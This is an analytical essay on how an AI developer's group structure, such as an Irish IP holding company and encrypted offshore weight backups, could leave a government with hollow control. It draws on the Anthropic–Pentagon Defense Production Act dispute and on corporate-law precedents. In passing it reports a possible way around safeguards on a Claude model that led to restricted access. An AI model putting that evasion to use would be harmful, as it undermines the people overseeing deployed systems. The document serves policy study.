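# Corporate Structures That Could Keep AI Developers' Assets Out of Government Control

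## Corporate groups and the powers a state can use against them

A large AI developer is usually a corporate group, meaning several legally separate companies under common ownership or control, each with its own property, contracts and staff. The group's most valuable asset is likely to be a set of model weights, the numbers learned in training that, with the code to run them, make up a working AI model. Patents, researchers and data centres also matter, and the group can spread them across different companies, sometimes in different countries. A government that takes control of an AI developer takes control of particular companies, so what it gains depends on how the group divides its property.

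Most of the ways companies divide a corporate group are old and ordinary. Firms create subsidiaries to limit their liability in lawsuits, hold patents abroad to pay less tax, and incorporate where the law suits their investors. Few AI developers have said that they arranged their companies to keep assets away from a state. A structure can have that effect without anyone intending it, so the effect alone is poor evidence of motive.

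### Companies, shares and boards

A company is a legal person. It can own a building, sign a contract, hire people, sue and go bankrupt in its own name, and its property and debts are separate from its owners'. Lawyers call this separate legal personality. The classic case is *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to make a bootmaker pay the debts of his failed company, even though he and his family held all its shares.

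The owners of a company hold shares. A share normally carries a vote and a claim on profits, but it does not give the shareholder ownership of the company's assets. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the business and appoints the executives, who direct the staff. Whoever holds most of the votes can therefore choose the board and, through it, control the company.

Companies, like people, can own shares in other companies. A company that controls another is its parent, and the controlled company is a subsidiary. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or if both have the same controller, so two subsidiaries of one parent are affiliates. A holding company mainly owns shares in other companies. An operating company employs staff, runs systems and serves customers.

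The rule about title applies at every level of the chain. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that Israel did not own companies in which it had held shares only through other companies, because owning a subsidiary's shares does not by itself make a parent the owner of the subsidiary's assets. A state that acquires a parent company is in the same position. It gains the votes that control the subsidiary, but must then use them to reach the subsidiary's property. This is a formality when the subsidiary is wholly owned and its directors comply, but not if a foreign court, a contract or an uncooperative board stands in the way.

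### Ring-fencing and the example group

Ring-fencing means placing assets in a separate legal entity so that a claim on, or control over, one company does not reach them. Regulators sometimes require it, as in Britain, where since 2019 the largest banks have had to keep household deposits in a different company from their trading business so that trading losses do not reach the deposits. Firms also ring-fence assets by choice. A lender that sells its loans to a special-purpose company, for example, does so partly to put them beyond the reach of its own creditors. The British regulator knows which assets are ring-fenced and enforces the separation. When a firm sets up its own ring-fence, the state may not know about the arrangement until it wants the assets inside, and the firm can usually change which assets are covered.

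An invented AI developer will serve as the example throughout. It has three companies.

| Company | What it owns | Whom it employs |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware parent | All the shares in the other two companies | A few senior executives |
| US operating company | Data centres in the United States; the contracts with customers | Nearly all the researchers and engineers |
| Irish IP holding company | The rights in the weights, the patents and the training code | A handful of lawyers and administrators |

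An IP holding company owns intellectual property and licenses it to other companies in its group. In the example, the operating company developed the first models, transferred the rights to the Irish company, and received a licence to keep using them (a licence-back), for which it pays a royalty. Under a second contract, it does research for the Irish company, which owns the results, so each new model belongs to the Irish company from the start. A change-of-control clause lets the Irish company end the licence if the operating company gets a new controller.

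The operating company keeps working copies of the weights on its servers in the United States, and the Irish company keeps one encrypted backup in Dublin. The operating company also has the engineers but holds only a licence to the weights, while the company with legal title has almost no engineers.

### What a state's powers attach to

Public debate on this subject tends to use the word "nationalization", which is too broad. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* instead treats the issue as one of custody, release authority, access controls and final decision rights, with formal seizure only as the extreme case. For a corporate group split into separate companies, it helps to ask whether a power applies to a company, an asset, a transaction or a person, because the answer can greatly change what the government obtains.

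A government can gain power over a company by buying its shares. The US government became a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, largely by converting grants under the CHIPS and Science Act into stock. Congress has been considering limits on the practice. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) proposed keeping stakes bought under the main purchasing section of the Defense Production Act below 15 per cent of a company. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reported that a Senate defence panel wanted an oversight board and briefings for the Pentagon's equity investments. In the example group, a majority stake in the Delaware parent would give the government control of the votes in all three companies. A majority stake in the operating company alone would give it control of the staff and the data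 centres, but would also allow the Irish company to end the licence.

A golden share is a special share that gives its holder vetoes. The US government took one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel. A golden share in the Delaware parent could let the government stop the group from selling the Irish company, if the terms covered such a sale, but it would not give the government any files.

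Receivership and appointed managers go further, because they displace the people in charge. The Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008 lets a US regulator put the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship or receivership and take over the powers of their shareholders, directors and officers. The regulator put both firms into conservatorship that year. Germany's Energy Security Act lets the government put a company that runs critical energy infrastructure under a trustee, who can vote the shares and replace the managers. No comparable US statute covers AI developers. If one did, a receiver at the operating company would inherit its contracts, including their termination clauses. A trustee with the parent's votes could replace the Irish directors, subject to Irish company law and an Irish court's view of the trustee's authority.

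A state can use powers over an asset regardless of who owns the company that holds it. The Military Selective Service Act allows the president to take possession of a plant, with compensation, if its operator refuses certain orders for the armed forces. No court has decided whether that power covers data centres. If it does, the government could take the buildings, the chips and probably the working copies of the weights stored there. It would not gain the engineers' services, and the Irish company would still claim the rights in the weights.

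A compulsory licence, by contrast, lets a government use an invention without giving it possession of anything. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, the federal government may use an invention covered by a US patent without the owner's consent, and the owner can only sue for compensation. That would include the Irish company's US patents, since US law governs them wherever their owner is. But the right to use a patented training method would not give the government the model's weights, which developers protect mainly by keeping them secret.

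Powers over a transaction apply when something changes hands or crosses a border. US investment review, under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, allows the president to block or unwind a foreign buyer's acquisition of a US business. A foreign fund bidding for the Delaware parent would face this review. The original transfer of rights to Ireland probably would not, if the Irish company's ultimate owners were American. Export licensing, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers some of what investment review misses. Copying a new version of the weights to Dublin is an export, and if the technology requires a licence, a refusal leaves the Irish backup out of date. A June 2026 export-control letter to Anthropic drew on this kind of power. Neither power does much about a copy that has already left the US.

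A power over a person lets a government order a company or a human being to do something and penalize them for disobeying. In the example, the government could order the parent and its executives, all in the United States, to have the Irish company hand over the backup. They control the votes that choose the Irish directors, so if they obeyed, the government could get a file that no American official could lawfully collect in Dublin. The best-known US power belongs to this category.

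### The Defense Production Act and the Anthropic dispute

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, allows the president to direct private industry in the name of national defence. Presidents have used it widely. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) gives examples including infant formula during the 2022 shortage, housing units for Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, and gas and electricity for Californian utilities. In 2023, the Biden administration used the act's information-gathering title to require AI companies to report on training and safety tests.

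On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. The company's Pentagon contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had accepted those limits, but in January Hegseth had directed that all Defense Department AI contracts adopt "any lawful use" language. He gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, and to invoke the Act to use the software anyway.

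*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published the next day by a law professor at Minnesota, is the most careful public analysis of what such an order could have demanded. The legally safest demand is for priority, which requires a company to fill the government's order before anyone else's. An AI developer would have to serve the government first, with the same model that other customers use. Agencies do this routinely, for software as well as hardware, and nobody in the dispute contested it.

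The Act also lets the president require a firm to accept a contract it is capable of fulfilling, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he deems necessary. The text is very broad, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court whose work Rozenshtein draws on, found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

If the Pentagon wanted Claude without the contractual limits, its lawyers could argue that the weights and capabilities stay the same and only the terms of sale change. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service, and that it sells nobody a version without them. Under the regulations, a firm may reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, which removes much of that protection. Rozenshtein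 thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favours the government here, though not decisively.

Forced retraining is harder to defend because a model retrained to drop its refusals looks like a new product, and the regulations by default let a firm decline an order for an item it does not supply. Some federal agencies hold that the Defense Production Act can still compel a firm to make unfamiliar products. Baker objects that Congress would have had to say so plainly, and it did not. The Act's text gives the government some support, since its definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. A developer could cite the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to order. That precedent is only partly useful, because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural statute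 that grants no power to compel production, while the Defense Production Act grants that power expressly. A developer could also argue that training choices are editorial choices protected as free speech, but that question remains open.

Joel Dodge, an industrial-policy lawyer at Vanderbilt, told AP that no government had used the Act to compel a company to provide a product it considered unsafe or to dictate a company's terms of service. Such an order would therefore be unprecedented, but not necessarily unlawful.

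In the example group, the government would first have to decide which company should receive the order. The operating company can supply access to the model, because it has the servers, the engineers and a licence. If the government demanded the weights themselves, the company could object that it has never supplied them and does not own them. The government could answer the second objection, at least in an American court, by citing section 707 of the Act, which shields anyone who obeys an order from liability for resulting damages. The operating company would therefore not have to pay damages in the United States for breaching the Irish licence, but an Irish court might not respect that shield.

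A wilful breach of a priorities or allocations order carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both; Davidson proposed raising the fine to $100,000. The fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so the main deterrent is the threat of prison for named executives. Even so, Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and sue immediately, and noted that the government might not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour.

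The administration did not carry out its threat, and no judge has ruled on these questions. By the Friday deadline, Lawfare reported, it had apparently opted for a supply-chain-risk designation instead. This is a purchasing measure that keeps a supplier's product out of government work but does not give the government access to anything.

Anthropic sued over designations under two statutes, winning one case and losing the other, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the first designation because its statute requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" and Anthropic had only enforced its contract in good faith. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one, under a statute that covers a risk from "any person". The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated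 the product within the statute's meaning by training restrictions into Claude. The test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has since challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

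In the second ruling, according to the law firm, the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. By that reasoning, the risk comes from whoever can change the model, and moving title to an affiliate in Dublin would not affect who can do that.

It remains disputed whether the Defense Production Act can compel a company to supply a product it does not make, whether an AI model without its usage limits is such a product, and whether forced retraining would breach the First Amendment. A divided group also raises the question of how far an order to one company binds a foreign affiliate. The Act's main powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. On 2 September the president signed a stopgap law that extended them only to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026).

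### Hollow control and look-through

Hollow control is legal control of a company that lacks what the state needs to run the business or achieve its aim. If the government in the example had bought only the operating company, the Irish company could have ended the licence, leaving the new owner with data centres full of files it had no licence to run. A determined government would probably run them anyway and pay compensation later. The engineers are a harder problem because they can resign. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former technical employee of a frontier lab who writes as jhallard describes a scenario in which rising government pressure drives out a few key researchers, then investors, then customers, until the state controls a company that has fallen behind its rivals. The scenario is a thought experiment, but it requires no special corporate structure, which suggests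 that ring-fencing is only one way a company can become hollow.

Look-through lets a state treat separate companies as one, or reach the assets and people behind a company, despite its separate legal status. A court may do this by "piercing the veil", which makes an owner answer for its company's obligations, usually after some abuse of the corporate form. A legislature can do it more simply, by writing a statute that binds a company "and its affiliates". Ordering the Delaware parent to use its votes in the Irish company has much the same effect but leaves the legal separation intact, since the order only requires the parent to exercise a power it already has. How well that works depends on whether the Irish directors comply and whether Irish law allows them to.

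## The argument that controlling one company can leave a state with little

A developer that counted on its corporate structure to frustrate a takeover would be relying on five premises:

1. A company outside the state's control can hold what the state wants, such as a model or the means to build the next one.
2. Title and contracts decide who gets access to it.
3. The state cannot compel the people who hold it elsewhere.
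4. The developer can separate it, at a bearable cost, before a trigger (an event or capability level that allows the state to intervene).
5. The state has no quick substitute.

If all five are true, the state ends up with hollow control, but if any one is false, the government probably gets what it wanted. Whether each is true depends on what the government is trying to do and on the asset involved, since a patent can be transferred with a signature while a data centre takes years to build.

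### Stopping a model, using it, or directing the next one

Stopping a model means making sure that nobody runs it. In the example group, a government that controlled the operating company could switch off the public service in an afternoon, with no licence and hardly any staff. But it would also have to account for every copy of the model, and the encrypted backup would still be in Dublin. Anyone with the key and some rented chips could use it to run the model again.

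To use an existing model, the government needs one copy, the code and chips to run it, and a few engineers who know how. The Dublin backup doesn't prevent this, because working copies are already on American servers. But the model might not do everything the government wants. In jhallard's scenario, the military obtains Claude without the contested contract terms, then finds that the model itself declines certain requests because Anthropic trained it to. Removing those refusals takes more training, by engineers willing to do it.

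Directing the development of the next model requires nearly everything the developer has for months: researchers, data, money, and a great deal of compute (the chips and power used for training). A copy of the current weights is only a starting point. The Irish company's claim to own the results of new research would also lead to a lawsuit, but resignations would do more damage.

A single move by the developer can therefore defeat one government aim and help another. Suppose the operating company wiped its American servers just before a takeover and left only the Dublin backup. The government would lose the model if it wanted to use it, but would have only one copy left to deal with if it wanted to stop it.

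### Weights, code, compute, knowledge, data and cash

| Asset | Copying it | Moving it | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours, though sending them abroad may need an export licence | Another training run, or a rival's model |
| Code | Minutes | Minutes | Slow without the people who wrote it |
| Compute | Impossible | Very slow at scale | Weeks for existing data centres, months or years for new chips |
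| Staff knowledge | Partial, through documents and teaching | As fast as a person can change jobs | Slow and uncertain |
| Data | Easy for stored datasets | Easy for stored datasets | Hard for feedback from users |
| Cash | Impossible | About a day | Easy for a government with a budget |

The ease of copying weights follows from their size, which is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) multiplied by the bytes that each one occupies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as a model with about one trillion parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter:

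1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Rounding each parameter to one byte halves the size and usually reduces quality only slightly. Sending two terabytes (16 trillion bits) over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes, and sending a model ten times larger takes about four and a half hours. A file for resuming training is bigger because it also stores the training algorithm's running averages. At a typical 12 bytes per parameter, it takes up 12 terabytes, which still fits on a small box of drives.

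This speed helps whoever acts first. The developer can copy the model to Dublin within an hour, and an official with administrator access to an American server can copy it just as fast. Running the model for a few users takes little hardware. One eight-chip Nvidia DGX B200 server has 1.44 terabytes of fast memory, enough for the one-byte version. Serving millions of customers takes thousands of these servers.

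Code takes up less space than weights but is harder to reuse. jhallard points out that a rival lab can use extra chips immediately but may struggle to use algorithmic improvements that depend on someone else's model design. This is less of a problem for a government that only wants to use a finished model, because the code that runs one is much simpler than the code that trains a new one.

Compute is the hardest asset to take abroad. According to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, smugglers often move AI chips in batches of a few thousand, while a leading developer would have to move millions. The example group owns its data centres, but many developers rent theirs from cloud providers. A government that took over such a developer would acquire a rental contract, and would need the provider's cooperation or a separate order against the provider.

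Staff know a good deal that nobody has written down, such as which surprising result to trust or why a training run went wrong. California does not enforce most non-compete clauses, so a researcher who resigns can start work at a rival almost immediately.

Stored data is as easy to copy as code, but some of the most useful data arrives continuously from users, as ratings, corrections and unusual requests. Developers train later models on this data, and it stops arriving when customers leave.

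Cash matters least to a government, which has its own, but the company's debts may matter more. Leading labs, jhallard notes, have signed compute contracts worth billions or tens of billions of dollars on the assumption that investors would keep paying. If a group collected royalties in Ireland and signed its chip contracts in the United States, the new owner of the operating company would owe the contract payments without receiving the royalties.

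### How quickly a captured model falls behind

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into a single index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held the highest score on the index, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. A government that seized the world's best model on its release day could therefore expect a better one to be released within about two months.

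At first the difference would be slight. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI calculates, so a model that stays as it is on the day of capture falls behind by:

- 14 × 7/52, or about 2 points, after seven weeks
- 7 points after six months
- 14 points after a year

Two points is within the margin of error for the leading models. The top score gains eight points in about seven months, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The rule fits GPT-5's history fairly well. Ten months after GPT-5's release, the leader was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was 12.5 points ahead, and the rule gives just under 12.

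The seven-week figure is somewhat short because Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader. Epoch AI says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

A captured model keeps its original capabilities, and for some military work a reliable older system is good enough. jhallard argues that cyberwarfare is different because small advantages in capability compound there. Time does not help a government that wants to stop a dangerous model, because the model stays as dangerous as it was while other developers catch up with it.

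### Where the premises are weakest

A separate company can hold title to a model, but the model has to run where the chips are. The example group's operating company cannot serve customers without a copy on its own servers, so a government that controls the company gets a copy too. The developer could make each server fetch a decryption key from Dublin when it starts. That would protect a machine that is switched off, but the chips need decrypted weights to run the model, and the people who operate the chips can usually access those weights. The American company would not need a copy if the Irish company ran the model in Ireland and the American company only passed on customers' requests, but the group does not have the large Irish data centres this would require.

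Legal title and contracts also give less control over a file than over a factory's supplies. A steel mill stops when its supplier stops delivering ore, but servers that already hold a model's weights keep running after the Irish company ends the licence, whether or not the law treats weights as property. Contracts matter more when a supplier has to keep providing something, such as rented computing power. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers are becoming a third party in disputes between labs and governments. It cites reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The government then temporarily restricted access to the model. For a developer that rents its chips, the cloud contract may be a bigger obstacle to a takeover than any licence from an Irish company.

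The difficulty of compelling people abroad matters less for an American developer, which has little outside the United States. Redwood Research observes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of data centres, have almost all their AI facilities in the country. The developer also depends on American banks and investors. Foreign units do sometimes defy their parent companies, as when the Chinese unit of the chipmaker Nexperia stopped taking orders from its Dutch headquarters in 2025. But the people whom a US government would find hardest to compel are in California, because even if it ordered a company to deliver a model, it could not make the engineers there do their best work.

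Assigning patents to an affiliate is easy because it only involves paperwork. Keeping the weights away from the American company is much harder, because its engineers need weights, code and compute together every day. The developer also has to repeat the separation for each new model.

Redwood Research goes further, concluding that a developer would lose its competitive position if it abandoned its American assets, unless it was already extremely far ahead. That conclusion applies to a whole company trying to leave and stay competitive. A ring-fence can have a smaller purpose, such as keeping one copy of today's model out of government control, and the shortage of chips abroad does little to prevent that.

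A government that only wants to use a good model has plenty of substitutes, because it can buy one from a rival developer or download one. The best open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The lag is six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one, rather than just not be significantly worse. The true gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and labs do not always release their best systems. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, Epoch AI found, so a government that preferred them would have waited somewhat longer.

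So withholding a released model delays a determined government by perhaps half a year. Withholding an unreleased one could delay it longer, since rivals may have nothing comparable. If the government instead wants to stop a model from being used, closing one company's service achieves little once anyone can download an equivalent.

### Ownership and control in the nationalization debate

Much of the political argument is about share ownership. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to give the government 50 per cent ownership of AI companies. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, objected, while Trump hinted that he liked the idea of government stakes. A government that owned half of a company's shares would receive half the dividends, but it would not necessarily have any say over the next training run.

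Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes taking over the two labs if they fail financially and running them as national laboratories under democratic control. Waiting for failure would avoid some conflict, since the owners of a bankrupt company have less to defend. But according to the essay, frontier models depreciate within months. A national laboratory would therefore inherit little of lasting value unless the staff stayed and the government kept paying for new models.

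According to an article in The Cairo Review, Washington is likely to gain authority over releases in stages while the labs stay in private hands. Reporting and testing would come first, then conditions on particular training runs and releases, then classified development and dependence on defence contracts. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only if those measures failed or a crisis occurred. The article describes a similar preference in Beijing, which has far stronger means of coercion but good reason to steer private labs rather than seize them. A nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

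No government has yet taken over a leading lab, so any estimate of how many researchers would leave is a guess. jhallard offers some indirect evidence. Senior OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic over disagreements about safety, and many of the most important researchers are now rich enough to quit any job. Meta hired top people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, yet by early 2026 it was still not back among the leading labs. This suggests that even a rich buyer cannot quickly rebuild a team, but it is weaker evidence of how many people would resign if the government became their employer, especially since many hold work visas that the government could threaten.

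jhallard also gives the best reason to expect staff to lose this power. Every leading lab is trying to automate its own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce, but one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research would look more like a defence contractor, and governments have decades of practice with those. On that view a patient government might do better to wait. It would then need the weights and the data centres more than the people, and those are easier to seize.

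## Holding companies and subsidiaries

A developer that wants to keep a model out of a company the state might seize needs at least one other company to hold it. Anyone can form a Delaware company within days for a few hundred dollars. Whether the second company protects the model depends on its position in the corporate group and who holds the votes in it.

### How separate companies divide assets

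*The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2000) describes the effect of forming a separate company as asset partitioning. The law gives each company its own pool of assets, and that company's creditors have first claim on the pool. Creditors here are everyone the company owes something under a contract, including a customer who has paid in advance for a year's access to a model.

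Limited liability stops a company's creditors from taking its shareholders' own property. Hansmann and Kraakman think it matters less than a lesser-known protection, which stops a shareholder's creditors from taking the company's property. A company could get something close to limited liability by writing it into its contracts. But without a legal rule protecting its property from its shareholders' creditors, it would need a waiver from everyone who ever lent money to any shareholder, which would be unworkable. *Organizational Law As Commitment Device* (Ricks 2016) questions this theory but calls it the dominant view among business law scholars.

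Hansmann and Kraakman use the example of a firm that owns both hotels and oil fields. A linen supplier can judge whether the hotels are sound but knows nothing about oil. If each business has its own subsidiary, a disaster in the oil fields does little harm to the hotels' ability to pay for linen, so the supplier can offer better terms. Using separate subsidiaries changes which creditors get paid first, but the parent's board has complete control over both businesses either way.

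The same goes for a creditor who takes over a shareholder's stake. He gets the shares but no direct claim on the hotels. A 5 per cent stake gives him little say in the company's decisions. If he holds all the shares, he can have the board sell the hotels, provided that the hotel company pays its own creditors first. A state that has seized all the shares can do the same.

### Seizing each company in the example group

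If the US government takes all the shares in the Delaware parent, Delaware law generally lets it, as sole shareholder, replace the directors by signing a document, without a meeting. The new board can then replace the operating company's directors the same way, putting the government's appointees in charge of the data centres within a day or two.

Replacing directors takes longer in Dublin. Irish law also lets a majority shareholder remove them, but normally requires 28 days' notice unless the company's constitution provides a quicker way. During that time, the old directors could end the operating company's licence, if a change at the top of the group counts as a change of control, or send the encrypted backup elsewhere. A government that expected this would first ask an Irish court for an injunction or put pressure on the directors personally. Once its own directors are in place, the government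 has the whole group, including its debts.

If the government takes only the operating company, it gets no votes in the parent or the Irish company, because the operating company owns no shares in either. The Irish directors still answer to the parent, which has just lost most of its business and so has a strong reason not to cooperate. The parent could form a new operating company that week, license the same model to it, and offer jobs to any engineers who resign. The new company would then have the staff and the rights to the model, but it would have no data centres.

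This outcome depends on the Irish company being the operating company's sister. If the operating company owned the Irish company, seizing the operating company would give the government the votes in both. A takeover of the operating company can therefore have completely different results in two groups with the same three companies, contracts and assets.

Seizing the Irish company is mainly an option for Ireland, since American officials have no direct power over shares on an Irish company's register. Whoever seized it would get royalty rights and a backup that is useless without its key, but no say in the operating company, which would keep running its own copies in the United States.

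### The argument that liability is dying

Companies have long arranged their property to make it hard for people who win lawsuits against them to collect. A company is judgment proof when it owns nothing that a court can take. In *The Death of Liability* (1996), the law professor Lynn LoPucki compared the liability system to a poker game in which players can win without putting chips in the pot. He argued that any American business could make itself judgment proof and that large ones were starting to do so.

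LoPucki's argument starts from principles that courts rarely question. Courts enforce a money judgment only against property the debtor owns, and at first only within their own territory. He imagines a manufacturer, Operations, that sells goods on credit. It sells its customers' unpaid bills to a subsidiary, Finance, which pays with money borrowed from a bank, and Operations passes the spare cash to its shareholders. Someone injured by a product then wins a large judgment against Operations. The victim can take the shares in Finance, but the bank collects from Finance before any shareholder does, and there may be nothing left. Courts seldom disregard a subsidiary merely because its owner gave it too little capital.

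LoPucki also describes a doctor who puts his house, practice and savings into a trust in the Cook Islands. The trust's terms require the trustee to ignore any instruction the doctor gives under duress, including one ordered by an American court. The court can threaten to jail him for contempt, but he will answer that he cannot comply. LoPucki doubts that American courts would make full use of that threat.

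James White, another law professor, called this story "fictional" in a reply, *Corporate judgment proofing* (1998), which examined financial data on almost all American public companies. According to Schwarcz's *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* (1999), White found that companies' assets had stayed at about 1.75 times their liabilities, and that they carried about as much liability insurance in 1995 as in 1981. A company with few assets to protect has little reason to buy insurance, so this is fair evidence that large groups had not stripped out their assets.

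The database is poor evidence about what happens inside a group. As Schwarcz points out, it combines a parent and its subsidiaries into one set of accounts, so moving every asset from one subsidiary to another would not show up. White also checked 22 randomly chosen companies in risky businesses and found no significant trend towards more subsidiaries, but the sample is small, and the number of subsidiaries does not show which of them holds the assets.

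Schwarcz's own argument depends on whether the parties to a deal are related. An unrelated buyer pays a fair price, so the seller receives cash that its creditors can take, and often owes tax as well. The creditors lose only if the seller pays that cash out to its shareholders. Companies in the same group can trade on terms that no unrelated party would accept, because the parent cares about the group's total. Schwarcz agreed that groups have a real temptation to do this, but thought that existing law, including the rules on bankruptcy and fraud, made it not worthwhile. LoPucki disputed this in *The irrefutable logic of judgment proofing*. Schwarcz (1999) replied in *Judgment proofing* that he had never claimed such schemes would not occur, only that they were unlikely to bring about the death of liability.

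White and Schwarcz argue more convincingly about large companies in general. But their replies are less reassuring to a government worried about a particular AI developer, because one developer can do what most companies never find worthwhile. Transferring model weights to an affiliate is also the kind of deal Schwarcz considered most tempting.

### What changes when the claimant is a state

A corporate group built to survive lawsuits may still be vulnerable to a government takeover, because some of LoPucki's devices fail against a state. For example, Finance is a subsidiary of Operations. This arrangement works well enough against an injured customer, because the bank gets paid first. But a government that took over Operations would also control the votes in Finance and could decide what happened to everything Finance holds.

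A state can also make threats that a private creditor cannot, such as imprisonment. LoPucki says governments enforce law in two main ways, by taking people's wealth and by locking them up. His argument is about taking wealth, so it does not address the prison penalty in the Defense Production Act.

A government that wants a particular AI model is in one respect worse off than a creditor, who will take anything that sells. Hiding a group's patents does little against a creditor if the group still holds a warehouse full of chips, but those chips are no substitute for the model the government wants.

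Keeping assets abroad protects them from states much as it does from creditors. The Cook Islands clause is harder to copy, because the doctor gave his property to a trustee who does not answer to him. The Irish company could adopt a rule that its directors must ignore a parent under government control, but a parent that owns all the shares can normally vote to change the company's constitution and then replace the directors. To prevent this, the group would have to give some of the votes to an outsider, who would also have a say in ordinary times.

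### General Aniline and Film

General Aniline and Film was an American maker of dyes, chemicals and cameras with roots in the German chemical combine I.G. Farben. By the Second World War, a company in Basel, later called Interhandel, was the registered owner of most of its shares. The US government took almost all the shares anyway in 1942. According to the International Court of Justice's *Interhandel (Switzerland v. United States of America)*, it did so on the grounds that the shares really belonged to I.G. Farben, or that I.G. Farben controlled General Aniline in some other way. Time described General Aniline as by far the biggest of 434 enemy companies that the US seized during the war.

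The Swiss company did not prevent the seizure because the shares it owned were in an American company with American factories. Its own property in Basel was out of American reach, but the government could take the shares without anyone's cooperation in Switzerland. The seizure also gave the government real control, because the company that held title to the assets also ran the business. In 1957 Time reported that General Aniline had grown under American stewardship to assets of $163 million, with sales of $133 million in 1956.

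Switzerland maintained that the Basel company had cut its ties with I.G. Farben in 1940, before the United States entered the war. Interhandel, the Swiss owner, sued in Washington in 1948, and an American judge ordered it to produce a Swiss bank's records. Swiss law forbade their release, and the judge dismissed the case when Interhandel did not fully comply. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court revived the case, holding that dismissal was too harsh when foreign law, not bad faith, had prevented full compliance. Switzerland had meanwhile gone to the International Court of Justice, which rejected its application in 1959 because Interhandel had not yet exhausted its remedies in American courts.

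Attorney General Robert Kennedy agreed to a settlement in December 1963. The government sold the shares in 1965 for over $329 million, according to the U.S. Court of Claims in *J. Robert Bonnar et al. v. the United States* (1971). The German weekly Jungle World reported that the Swiss bank that had taken over Interhandel received about 515 million francs. That was roughly $120 million at the time, or a little over a third of the sale price.

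The foreign holding company was worth a good deal of money to its owners 23 years later, but it did not keep the business out of government hands. The United States was at war and used a wartime statute against what it said was enemy property, so a peacetime government would need another legal basis. Even so, if the example group had an Irish or Swiss parent, its American data centres would still be in the United States, within the government's reach.

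### Binance's alleged Tai Chi plan

Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange that Changpeng Zhao founded in 2017, ran its international platform through a Cayman Islands company while serving customers in the United States. According to a complaint by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a consultant warned Zhao and other senior officials in November 2018 that continuing this way was a "high" risk, and proposed setting up an American company, which he called the "Tai Chi" entity.

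The American company would give regulators something to regulate, which is a different idea from hiding an asset. Under the heading "Insulate Binance from US Enforcement", the consultant's presentation proposed that the company appear to be a separate operation with its own managers and staff, according to The Trusted Professional's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Finance Magnates reported that the company would receive inquiries in place of the Cayman parent and accept "nominal fines in exchange for enforcement forbearance". According to a passage of the complaint quoted by the newsletter writer Molly White, the consultant also suggested talks with the SEC "with no expectation of success and solely to pause potential enforcement actions".

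Binance denied in 2020 that it had based its American structure on the "Tai Chi" plan. The SEC claimed in June 2023 that Binance had carried out much of the plan, according to The Block's *SEC claims Binance implemented much of a so-called 'Tai Chi' plan* (2023). The consultant's slides show what he proposed, but they are weaker evidence of what Zhao intended. The better evidence in the complaint is about daily operations. By 2020 the head of the American company was running a project to win control from Binance over matters such as fees, which an independent company would not have needed. She named it "Project 1776" because, she told a colleague, it was "for our independence" (HackerNoon published this part too).

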